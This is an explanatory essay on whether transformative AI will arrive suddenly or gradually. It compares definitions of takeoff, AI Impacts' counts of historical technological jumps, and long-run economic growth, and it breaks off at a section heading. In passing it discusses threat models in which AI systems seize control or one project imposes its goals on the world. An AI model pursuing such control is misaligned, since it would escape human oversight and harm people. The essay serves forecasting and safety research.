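# Will transformative AI arrive suddenly or gradually? What past technological and biological transitions can and cannot tell us

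## What would count as a sudden or a gradual change?

Takeoff speed is how quickly the world passes from artificial intelligence (AI) about as useful as a human worker to AI that far surpasses people or has transformed the economy. Some researchers expect this transition to take days or weeks, others expect years, and sceptics doubt that anything so dramatic will happen at all. Nobody has seen such a transition, so forecasters often argue from past ones, such as the arrival of inventions far better than anything before them, the coming of agriculture and industry, the spread of electricity, and the evolution of the human brain.

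Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that a machine of human-level intelligence might far surpass human intelligence within a short time. In a 2018 essay, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that weaker AI systems would transform the world before such a machine existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of a sudden takeoff, went through Christiano's essay passage by passage in a published conversation (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Part of the disagreement is about words. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* opens by complaining that different people can use "gradual", "slow", "fast" and "discontinuous" to mean entirely different things.

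### Transformative AI and takeoff

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In 2016, its *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defined the term as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition concerns effects on the world, so a system could meet it without resembling a human mind.

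Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI has proved hard to use. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reports that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares the definitions then in use, identifies a difficulty with the comparison to past revolutions. Examples of impressive AI are easy to give, such as systems that outperform people in a wide array of jobs or make major contributions to science, but it is much less clear what it would mean for such systems to cause a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

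In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) reports that Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague at Open Philanthropy, uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that makes gross world product (the value of everything the world economy produces in a year) grow by about 20 to 30% a year. That is roughly ten times the growth rate when Davidson wrote. At 3% a year the world economy doubles in about 23 years, at 20% in less than four, and at 30% in about two years and eight months.

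A number makes the idea testable but leaves out some possibilities. An AI system that caused a catastrophe before making anyone richer would never show up in growth statistics, though few people would deny that it had transformed the world. The looser definition, an effect at least comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, covers this case too. Cotra's figure is best treated as a measure of economic transformation.

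Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far greater capability or economic effect. Timing it requires a defined start and end. Bostrom starts it when a machine reaches human-level general intelligence and ends it when the machine becomes radically superintelligent, or far better than people in virtually every area. Writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra objects that both points are hard to pin down, and she prefers to time changes in the outside world, specifically progress in physical technology. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft would make in each calendar year if AI took over all the intellectual work that scientists and engineers now do in them. One and a half years would be a modest improvement, while hundreds would make the world unrecognisable to the people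 living in it.

### Continuity, speed and the thing measured

People who argue about takeoff often confuse three questions: whether progress is continuous, how long it takes, and whether they are measuring AI's capabilities or its effects on the economy.

Progress is continuous when each new system is only somewhat better than the last, and discontinuous when one system far surpasses its predecessors. Either kind of progress can be fast or slow. A laboratory might jump overnight from a feeble system to a human-level one and then need thirty years to get much further, which would be a discontinuous but slow takeoff. If hundreds of small improvements carried AI over the same distance in eighteen months, the takeoff would be continuous but fast. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares this second case to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points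 a millimetre away, yet the slope is too steep to ski.

Davidson released a model of AI takeoff in January 2023. In the model, AI improves without any leap, but Davidson still expects only about three years to pass between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expects significantly superhuman systems within about another year. These figures rest on a good deal of guesswork. Davidson's estimate of how much effective computing power must grow to get from the 20% system to the 100% system ranges from a factor of ten to a factor of a billion, with most weight near ten thousand. The model does show that a forecast can describe a takeoff that is gradual and still over in four years.

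Whether a change looks continuous also depends on the chart's time resolution. The rise of industry looks like a near-vertical jump on a chart of the last ten thousand years, but like a gradual slope on one with a point for every year.

The gap between capability and economic effect can be very wide. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), distinguishes what AI can do, how far organisations have put it to work, and how far society has changed as a result. It cites a large 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task. They gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. These dates are not very reliable as forecasts, since Sarma and colleagues note that changing a question's wording can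 move such answers by ten to fifteen years, and other methods now put the arrival of human-level AI in the 2030s. But the 69-year gap is far larger than any wording effect they describe, and it suggests that many AI researchers regard ability and adoption as very different things.

In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky observes that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy takes up most of the remaining time before anyone receives it. AI that cut the design time to an hour would be a great advance in capability but would barely change the date of the first injection. For the same reason, Davidson's three years are a forecast about capability, starting when AI is able to do a fifth of all jobs, whether or not any employer has installed it.

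### Three definitions compared

In a short analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo compares Bostrom's speeds with the test Christiano proposed in 2018. AI Impacts has also studied discontinuities in the history of technology, and its method for measuring their size provides a third definition.

| Definition | Quantity | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's three speeds | Time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence | Slow: decades or centuries. Moderate: months or years. Fast: minutes to days. |
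| Christiano's test | World output | Slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise fast. |
| AI Impacts' discontinuity | Any measure of a technology with an established trend | A single advance puts the measure well above its extrapolated trend. The size is the number of years of earlier progress that the advance equals. |

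If a measure has been rising by two units a year and one invention lifts it twenty units above the trend, that invention is a ten-year discontinuity. The rule applies to one advance on one measure, so the same technology can produce a sudden change on one measure and a gradual change on another. It doesn't show how the rest of the economy will change afterward. Christiano's test is based on total economic output rather than individual inventions.

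Bostrom and Christiano also use the same words for different things. Suppose world output doubles over four years and then doubles again in one. Christiano would call this takeoff slow, but if machine intelligence kept pace with the economy, it would be moderate on Bostrom's scale because it lasted a few years. Bostrom thought a moderate or fast takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one. Readers who assume that he and Christiano mean the same thing by "slow" will misunderstand both views.

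Christiano's "slow" has little to do with the everyday meaning, as converting his test into yearly growth shows. An economy that doubles in *T* years grows at an average rate of 2^(1/*T*) − 1 a year, which is about 19% for a four-year doubling and 100% for a one-year doubling. Christiano adds a parallel condition, that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year doubling, or growth of about 9% and then 41%. World output grew by about 3% a year when Davidson wrote in 2021, and output per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. So a slow takeoff would begin with growth at six times the present rate, very close to the bottom of Cotra's range for transformative AI, and would end with growth at more than thirty times the present rate. In the first four years of a slow takeoff, the world economy would add as much output as it would add in 23 years at 3% growth.

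Kokotajlo applied the test to rough estimates of world output since prehistory, looking for any doubling that took *n* years without an earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less. He found two. World output seems to have doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. The figures for such remote periods are sparse, and Kokotajlo is less sure of the second case. Nothing later qualifies, so even the industrial revolution, the usual example of an abrupt change, was a slow takeoff by Christiano's standard. The test compares each acceleration with the one before it, and the economy had been speeding up for some time before there were factories.

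### Why a smooth curve can still surprise people

The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model of how a takeoff might pass Christiano's test and still feel abrupt. In this model, AI can substitute perfectly for human work, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table holds human output at 100 and starts four years before AI output equals it.

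| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The first one-year doubling runs from year 4 to year 5. In the four years before it, total output rose from 101 to 200, and any ordinary growth in human output would make that a full doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. AI output grows at the same rate throughout, with no breakthrough. Yet in year 1 AI adds about 2% to world output, which an observer could attribute to a good year for trade, and in year 4 the economy grows by half. People tracking AI output would have seen it triple every year from the start, while people who looked only at the world economy would have seen perhaps two years of clearly unusual growth before the one-year doubling.

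A small difference in growth rate can also change the label. If AI output quadrupled each year, the first one-year doubling of the economy would begin when AI output was only half of human output. The economy would have grown by roughly half, or somewhat more, over the preceding four years, so the takeoff would count as fast. On this model, the takeoff would count as slow if AI output grew less than about threefold each year, though the curves just above and below that rate look much alike. Whether a takeoff is "slow" or "fast" in Christiano's sense is therefore a weaker guide to how life in those years would feel than the words suggest. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that writers should instead use "smooth" and "sharp", because readers will predictably take "slow takeoff" to mean that powerful AI is a long way off.

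### What the parties disagree about

Most people who argue about takeoff expect rapid change once AI is good enough. In her blog post, Cotra describes a fast view, in which AI that automates AI research becomes unfathomably superhuman within months and then produces centuries' worth of new technology in months, weeks or days. She also describes a slow view, in which AI must first automate the physical work of building chips and machines as well, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. The outliers are the sceptics, who think that automating science would speed up research modestly or merely keep it from stagnating. Cotra suspects that many of them now expect human-level AI quite soon but still expect no takeoff.

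The fast and slow camps disagree mainly about what happens before extremely capable AI is built. Christiano argues that someone will first build a slightly worse AI, which would already transform the world, producing almost as much growth and military power. The most powerful systems will therefore emerge in a world that their predecessors have already changed drastically.

Yudkowsky accepts the first step, in a sense he considers harmless, but rejects the second. He points out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction in Chicago, there was a pile in the same room that almost did, and that people had already experimented with nuclear systems without getting much net power out of them. Some quantity was rising smoothly, but not the one that mattered to the outside world. He expects AI to follow a similar pattern. Weaker systems will run into regulation and slow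 adoption, and world output will stay near its trend until a system crosses a threshold beyond which these obstacles no longer hold it back. He summarizes this as "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Christiano's test would count this as a fast takeoff, though an economic test may not apply to an event that ends the economy.

The two also disagree about timing. Christiano maintains that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, because on his graph the gradual curve has already risen a long way while the sudden curve is still flat. Yudkowsky replies that Christiano assumes his conclusion by fixing the date at which superintelligence becomes possible, when someone who believes in gradual progress will usually expect that date to be later. Cotra similarly concedes that slower takeoffs probably go with longer waits for the first fully automated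 scientist. Christiano's claim holds if the date is the same in both scenarios, but the dispute over takeoff gives no particular reason to think it would be.

Agreeing on definitions would not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

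### What is at stake

Whether the change is sudden or gradual affects how much warning people get. The post *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* argues that if takeoff is fast, the danger that AI systems will seize control will never look much more obvious than it does today, and the few people already worried about it will have to do most of the research on preventing it. If takeoff is slow, many of the same problems will first appear in weaker systems that cannot do irreparable harm, and many more people will have reason to study them. Yudkowsky doubts that the extra time would be used well. He says that Covid-19 arrived in fairly predictable waves, yet regulators kept to their leisurely pace and rich countries did not rush to build more factories once they had their own vaccines.

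The speed of the change also affects whether one company or country could pull far ahead of everyone else. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) explains that Bostrom feared a single AI project might become so advanced relative to its rivals that it could impose its goals on the whole world. Brundage also presents an objection from the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that intelligence is only a name for being good at many mental tasks by means of many separate parts. He therefore sees no single place to improve it, and no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world combined.

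How much a lead matters depends more on the speed of progress than on its continuity. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another. If AI-driven science makes as much progress each year as used to take two years, the leader's technology is one year ahead. If it makes as much as used to take two hundred, the leader is a century ahead, and Cotra thinks a lead of about that size in weapons would probably be decisive. Smooth but very fast progress would produce such a lead without any single jump, provided the leader could keep its advances to itself.

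### Arguing from precedent

A forecaster can estimate how long a bridge will take to build in two ways. The inside view is a forecast from the causes at work in the particular case, made here by studying the plans, counting the piers and crews, and adding up the months. The outside view is a forecast from how long similar bridges took. Those bridges are the reference class, and the share of them that finished on time is the base rate for finishing on time. The outside view includes the delays that nobody thinks of in advance, but it depends on someone's judgment about which bridges are similar.

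Bostrom's case for a quick takeoff is largely an inside view. He treats the growth of a machine's intelligence as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it, and argues that effort would soar after machines reached human level while difficulty probably would not. Katja Grace made a small outside-view check in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6*. If more effort brings faster progress, a surge of funding should make a technology improve faster. She compared public funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, with several indicators of how the technologies improved, and found surprisingly little relationship. As she recognised, one technology is a very small reference class. Publicly funded human researchers may also be a poor guide to machines that redesign themselves. The example illustrates the method, and it also shows how quickly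 people arguing about AI end up arguing about which cases resemble it.

Forecasters draw on several kinds of precedent. Some past inventions, such as nuclear weapons, jumped far above the trend of earlier progress, and the frequency of such jumps gives a first base rate for sudden change. Growth in the world economy has sped up at least twice, with farming and with industry, and may be able to do so again. Steam, electricity and computers took decades to bring large economic benefits, because firms first had to rebuild their factories and offices around them. Human and chimpanzee brains are built on much the same plan, yet only humans have worked out how to fly to the Moon, which may mean that a small change in design can produce a large change in ability. Other turning points in evolution offer evidence about how hard intelligence is to produce and whether it tends to arrive in leaps. Earlier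 tools that helped people make better tools are a partial precedent for AI that does AI research. Forecasters can also use the history of AI itself to check whether progress has been smooth so far and how well earlier predictions have held up.

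## How often has a technology jumped far ahead of its trend?

The simplest way to use history is to treat AI as one more technology and count how often earlier ones leapt far ahead of their trends. Frequent leaps would give a forecaster some reason to expect one in AI, even without a theory of what would cause it. If leaps are rare, anyone who predicts one needs to explain why AI should be unusual. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which the research group AI Impacts published in 2015 and revised until April 2020, attempts such a count.

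### How AI Impacts measured jumps

Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo looked for inventions that seemed likely to have produced a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They used their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a bounty. For each invention they chose one or more measures, such as the weight of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and collected the historical data. At each data point, they used the earlier data to decide whether progress had been linear or exponential, then extended that trend to the new date.

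The size of each discontinuity is the number of years it ran ahead of that trend. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals ten to a hundred years of progress, and large if it equals at least a hundred.

Some of these figures mean little. The group's data on book production, for example, has one point every fifty or hundred years and is quite noisy, so a point a century ahead of the curve is not very surprising. The researchers therefore also judged whether each discontinuity was robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it.

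A study of 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology found 88 jumps of more than ten years ahead of trend, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust. These 14 came from ten events, because a single invention can cause jumps in several trends at once.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
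| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
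| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| R-7 intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. Many of the records cover centuries, so the average trend had only a roughly 0.1% chance of such a jump in any given year. If that chance were constant, it would come to about 1% over a decade and nearly 10% over a century. Pooling the years of every trend gives a lower annual rate, about 0.02%, though thousands of early years with poor data strongly affect that figure.

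Large, robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points but contributed about 14% of total progress in the average trend. The 0.1% figure is the better starting point for estimating whether a technology will jump next year. If we already know that a technology will eventually improve enormously, the 14% is more useful for estimating how much of that improvement will come at once.

Grace (2020) writes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the results made her think large discontinuities are more common than she had believed, though still not very common. She expects further checking to correct many details, but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries. Several famous inventions are not on the list. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast. Whitney's cotton gin was probably a moderate jump, against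 a very noisy trend. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43, but the group found no clear leap in the number of books.

### Four jumps and their causes

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the old pace of two doublings per thousand years, those eleven further doublings would have taken more than 5,000 years, and AI Impacts' extrapolation gives about 7,000. Grace suggests several reasons for the jump. Earlier explosives released chemical energy, while fission, which physicists had only recently discovered, releases the far greater energy stored in atomic nuclei. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, and a smaller amount does not explode at all. By the time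 physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

The atomic bomb did not clearly provide more explosive power per dollar than conventional explosives, although AI Impacts' evidence on cost is weak. This measure also leaves out the military and political effects of a single bomb that can destroy a city.

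Transatlantic speed jumped for a different reason. Aeroplanes got faster for years before they could fly far enough to cross the ocean, so the record rose all at once when they could. Ships held the record until 1919, and passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet at a time, and the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles, which took another sixteen years to reach. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed without stopping in 1919, in a modified bomber, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

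Intercontinental missiles also had to reach a threshold of range, and the laws of motion set a minimum size for the resulting jump in speed. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it moves like a thrown stone. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees with speed *v* lands *v*²/*g* away, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. To travel 1,600 miles, just enough to cross the Atlantic, it must start at about five kilometres a second, which gives it a ground speed of roughly 7,000 knots. That is about 24 times the 288 knots of the Lockheed Constellation of 1945, the fastest aeroplane in AI Impacts' table of Atlantic crossings. The Soviet R-7, which first flew successfully in August 1957, was faster still, at about 10,000 knots.

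Grace points out that someone who followed the trends in rocket and aeroplane speeds could have predicted this jump in the speed of weapons delivery. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, and a simple calculation gave the speed a rocket needed for intercontinental range.

High-temperature superconductors were harder to foresee. A superconductor loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists found the first one, mercury, in 1911. It had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin, and over the next 75 years the record temperature rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year. Physicists thought the leading theory, from 1957, ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, which was more surprising given the theory than given the trend. A related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, reached more than 90 kelvin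 the following year, and by 1988 the record was around 125. The jump came from a new class of materials, in which nobody had yet made the easy discoveries.

### Where jumps cluster

AI Impacts sorted its measures by how closely they track what people want from a technology. A feature, such as the size of a ship, is a good quality but not the main goal. A performance measure, such as the effectiveness of a syphilis treatment, is closer to the technology's purpose. The group also separated measures of usable products from technical measures such as the intensity of light.

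| Kind of measure | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Trends with a large discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 69% |
| Technical features | 8 | 1.0 | 38% |
| Product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 0% |
| All others | 8 | 0.6 | 13% |

The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun show that a technology can far exceed its predecessors on one measure without being much more useful. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years before selling it to a company that used it to lay cables. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. But it carried a small payload, wore out its barrel quickly and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Engineers may have been able to build such a gun for some time without having any reason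 to.

Takeoff concerns broad effects, such as how much useful work AI can do, so the performance measures are probably the better guide. They jumped least, but there are only six of them. The count for product features is also weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the 38 trends rank tall structures in different ways, and a single tower can appear in several of them.

Jumps often came with a change in the pace of later progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The superconductor temperature record, for example, went from rising by about 0.4 kelvin a year to rising by 5.7. The brightest artificial lights improved by about half a percent a year before a jump in the 1940s, and by an average of 90% a year for the next 65 years. If AI follows this pattern, a sudden advance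 would be a sign of faster progress to come. Grace made the count at a glance, though, and says someone should check it before relying on it.

Faster growth did not always last. With five successive pyramids, ancient Egyptians raised the record height for a structure from 13 metres to 146.5 metres in about a century. Nobody built anything more than a fifth taller than the last of these until the Eiffel Tower in 1889.

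### Why fast-moving fields rarely register a large jump

Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress makes the same jump count for more in a slow-moving field than in a fast-moving one. If a measure grows exponentially at a yearly rate *g*, an advance that multiplies it by *J* puts it ln(*J*)/ln(1 + *g*) years ahead of its trend. A fourfold jump is worth about 139 years in a field that improves by 1% a year, which counts as large, but only about six years in a field that improves by 25% a year, which doesn't count as moderate. An advance in the faster field would have to multiply the measure by about nine to be worth ten years, and by about five billion to be worth a hundred.

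AI is one of the faster-moving fields. In an online discussion of this research, one participant imagined a government secretly spending a trillion dollars on an AI project when the largest projects cost about $100 million. The secret project would have ten thousand times the budget of its largest rivals. At the rate at which leading AI projects were then increasing their use of computing power, it would be just under four years ahead of the trend.

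AI Impacts examined two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and found no jump of more than ten years ahead of trend in either. This gives little assurance against a jump with serious effects, because in a field where each year brought enormous changes, even a four-year jump could matter a great deal.

### A less selective sample

AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its 32% is at best a loose upper bound for technologies in general. Nuño Sempere, who had earlier suggested cases to the group, tried to correct for this by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's coverage of the history of technology, which had not been compiled with jumps in mind. They included aviation, printing, condoms, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines. He read briefly about each, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its history contained a discontinuity.

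Sempere concluded that 19 of the 50 technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, a base rate of 24%. These were in aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium production, radar, radio, the automobile, transistors and PCR, a method of copying DNA.

Sempere's standard was looser than AI Impacts', so he assumed that about a third of these cases would prove large and robust on closer study. That leaves four technologies in 50, or a prior of roughly 10%. Earlier findings give this assumption some support. AI Impacts had already investigated eight of the 50 technologies. Sempere considered nearly all eight to be big discontinuities, but AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in only three.

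He also estimated how long a technology takes to jump if it ever does. He left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the start of the technology if that was later. The average wait was 88 years, or a chance of about 1% a year. Combined with the 10% prior, this gives about 0.1% a year for a technology picked at random, the same figure AI Impacts reached.

For AI, Sempere raised the 10% to about 30%, partly because GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, may itself have been a discontinuity. If AI is a technology that jumps at all, he put the yearly chance at about 2%, also higher than his general estimate. He said he had no principled method for these adjustments and relied on his experience as a forecaster. He also said the estimates might apply only while humans do the research.

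The 30% covers a jump at any point in AI's history, of which takeoff is only a part. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought 24% a reasonable estimate for a big discontinuity at some time in the life of a field, but gave less than a 5% chance of one around the time AI reaches roughly human level. That figure didn't allow for the possibility that his whole approach was wrong. He based the lower estimate on the narrower window, the decades of effort already put into AI, and the lack of any visible cause for a jump. Sempere's figures are consistent with this. A 30% chance that AI is a jumping technology, with a 2% yearly chance of a jump if it is, implies about a 5% chance in a typical decade. But the decade in which AI reaches human level may not be typical, and people who expect a sudden takeoff generally believe it won't be.

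Shah also questioned several of the 12 cases. For instance, the use of petroleum may have risen abruptly, but so does the use of any product that displaces a worse one. He would rather know whether people's ability to heat their homes or travel long distances rose abruptly.

Another reader objected to the whole exercise in the comments on Sempere's survey, arguing that with enough hindsight and archival digging, a researcher can always find some measure that rose smoothly. Even the Industrial Revolution and the spread of the coronavirus look continuous on a suitable graph. But a smooth trend helps no one if only a few specialists watched it, without knowing what it would lead to. The reader thought a more useful test would be whether the change was sudden for other large groups and the way they made decisions, as the arrival of European ships may have been for the Aztecs.

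Sempere replied that he had not been explaining discontinuities away. He had counted radar as a discontinuity even though it improved over several versions during the Second World War, because progress was so fast. He noted that radar had also disrupted German decision-making, since German submarines became much less effective. If he had mistaken some jumps for gradual progress, his 24% would still be a lower bound on the true rate.

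This reply defends his count, but the objection has force against the method in general. AI Impacts' treatment of the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship the world had ever seen, shows how much the result depends on the choice of curve. Against an exponential trend, the ship was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the sizes of British warships, which the group used as a stand-in for ships in general, fit a hyperbolic curve better, one that rises towards infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

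### Reasons for treating AI as an exception

A forecaster can accept a low base rate and still think AI is special. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the arguments for this view. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. AI Impacts found none of the arguments convincing, but it wrote the review when it had verified only about five discontinuities. Several of its counterarguments rely on jumps being extremely rare, and the later findings weaken those counterarguments.

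Some people argue that intelligence may be a single simple algorithm, which researchers could find in one step or a few. If the algorithm is also valuable, each step would bring huge progress. Some suspect that intelligence is simple because evolution produced it fairly quickly, or because they can imagine that other intellectual work requires little beyond the mental moves used to play the board game Go. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps. The argument would be much stronger with evidence that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

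Another argument is that the first AGI might introduce a new kind of ability at a level that already matters to the world, just as the first roller coaster was already fun, without a long series of barely enjoyable ones before it. AI Impacts replies that any ability important enough to transform the economy would also improve something people already measured, such as the capacity to turn resources into profit. Starting at a high level would therefore appear as a jump in an older, broader trend, and such jumps are rare.

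Large jumps do happen, however. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a new kind of technology that performed well from the start. It could carry a 98-word message in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took more than a week. As AI Impacts' answer implies, the broader measure, the speed of short messages across the ocean, jumped by more than two thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. The answer gives a good reason to look at broad trends, but a new technology can still start far above them.

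One argument for a sudden jump is that an advanced AI system takes great effort to develop but very little to copy, so there could be a huge number of AGIs soon after the first. A related argument is that training a system takes much more computing power than running it, so whoever can train one AGI can immediately run many. AI Impacts points out that all software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines at once, but each of those machines already has a slightly worse audio player, so the world's supply of music playback barely changes. In the same way, copies of the first AGI would replace copies of a system that was almost as good. Copying doesn't create a jump by itself, but if the first AGI did far outclass its predecessor, copying would spread that advantage very quickly and could make the jump much larger.

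The argument that AI's uneven skills could cause a sudden jump resembles the story of the transatlantic aeroplane. An AI system can replace a person in a job only when it is good enough at every part of the job, and by then it will be far better than a person at some parts. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for general use, they may be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve abruptly as the cars become common. AI Impacts replies that this should happen whenever one kind of system replaces another, and that such replacements are common while large discontinuities are not. It adds that new technology can usually help people with parts of a job before it takes over the whole job. The second point seems stronger, because thresholds produced two of the ten clearest jumps in the group's own study. An AI system that can do half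 of a programmer's work is already useful, whereas an aeroplane that could fly only halfway across the Atlantic was no use for crossing it.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on past inventions

In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about what the history of invention shows. Christiano expects a slightly worse version of any important technology to come first and to have nearly as much effect. Yudkowsky replied that he had trouble thinking of a clear case. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but the prototypes weren't just slightly slower aeroplanes. No one launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth as many transactions.

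Christiano did not regard the Wright brothers as a counterexample. Their aeroplane needed a lot of improvement before it was important, and few people were working on flight because the first aeroplanes were worth so little. As a technology becomes more valuable, more people work on it, they use up the easy improvements, and progress becomes smoother. He expected AI to be an enormous industry by the time it could transform the world, which would make it hard for a small group to pull far ahead.

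Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for Christiano, because the first ones had an immense effect as soon as they worked. But they also followed a sudden and very large increase in spending, which fits part of his account. AI Impacts found that performance measures jump less than features, which gives his view some indirect support, because people presumably put more effort into performance. However, Grace lists the effect of effort on jumps among the questions the study left open.

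Yudkowsky doubted that a large industry would be enough to prevent a jump, because a field can receive a lot of money while hardly anyone works on the decisive idea. People were spending heavily on other ways to travel before the first aeroplane, and on other military research before the first nuclear reactor. Christiano thought that the most important AI systems would instead be ordinary examples of a technology already earning trillions of dollars. But he said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if research spending leapt from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

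Some researchers who joined the discussion later doubted that a list of past inventions was relevant at all. Rob Bensinger imagined an alien telling people in 1800 that new physics would one day allow a bomb able to destroy a city. He argued that to judge whether such a bomb might destroy the whole Earth, they should study physics as best they could, because they would learn almost nothing from the history of ships and buildings. He thought the relevant facts for AI were about how minds work, especially since human intelligence had already taken over the world once.

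Shah agreed that entirely new physics would be a good reason to depart from the base rate. He saw nothing comparable in AI, which he expected to reach human level by scaling up existing methods, so he stayed near his starting figure of about 5%. Richard Ngo, another participant, thought that past inventions were informative even if minds have nothing in common with bombs or ships, because humans do the inventing in every case. If people have rarely made great leaps of insight, AGI is more likely to come by a route that doesn't require one.

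## Does the long history of economic growth point to another speed-up?

Christiano's test for takeoff applies to the whole world economy, whose growth has already sped up greatly. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) compiles estimates of world output from prehistory to 2019, based mostly on earlier scholars' figures for population and income. The table gives some of these estimates in billions of 1990 dollars, with the average doubling time since the previous date listed.

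| Year | World output | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 1.6 | |
| AD 1 | 78 | 1,800 years |
| 1000 | 120 | 1,600 years |
| 1500 | 274 | 420 years |
| 1820 | 741 | 220 years |
| 1913 | 2,767 | 49 years |
| 1950 | 5,318 | 39 years |
| 2019 | 73,600 | 18 years |

Some forecasters read this record as a single curve, on which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Others see long periods of steady growth separated by a few changes of pace. Either reading can support a forecast of another speed-up, but the forecasts would differ in when it comes and how abrupt it is.

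### The mathematics of a single curve

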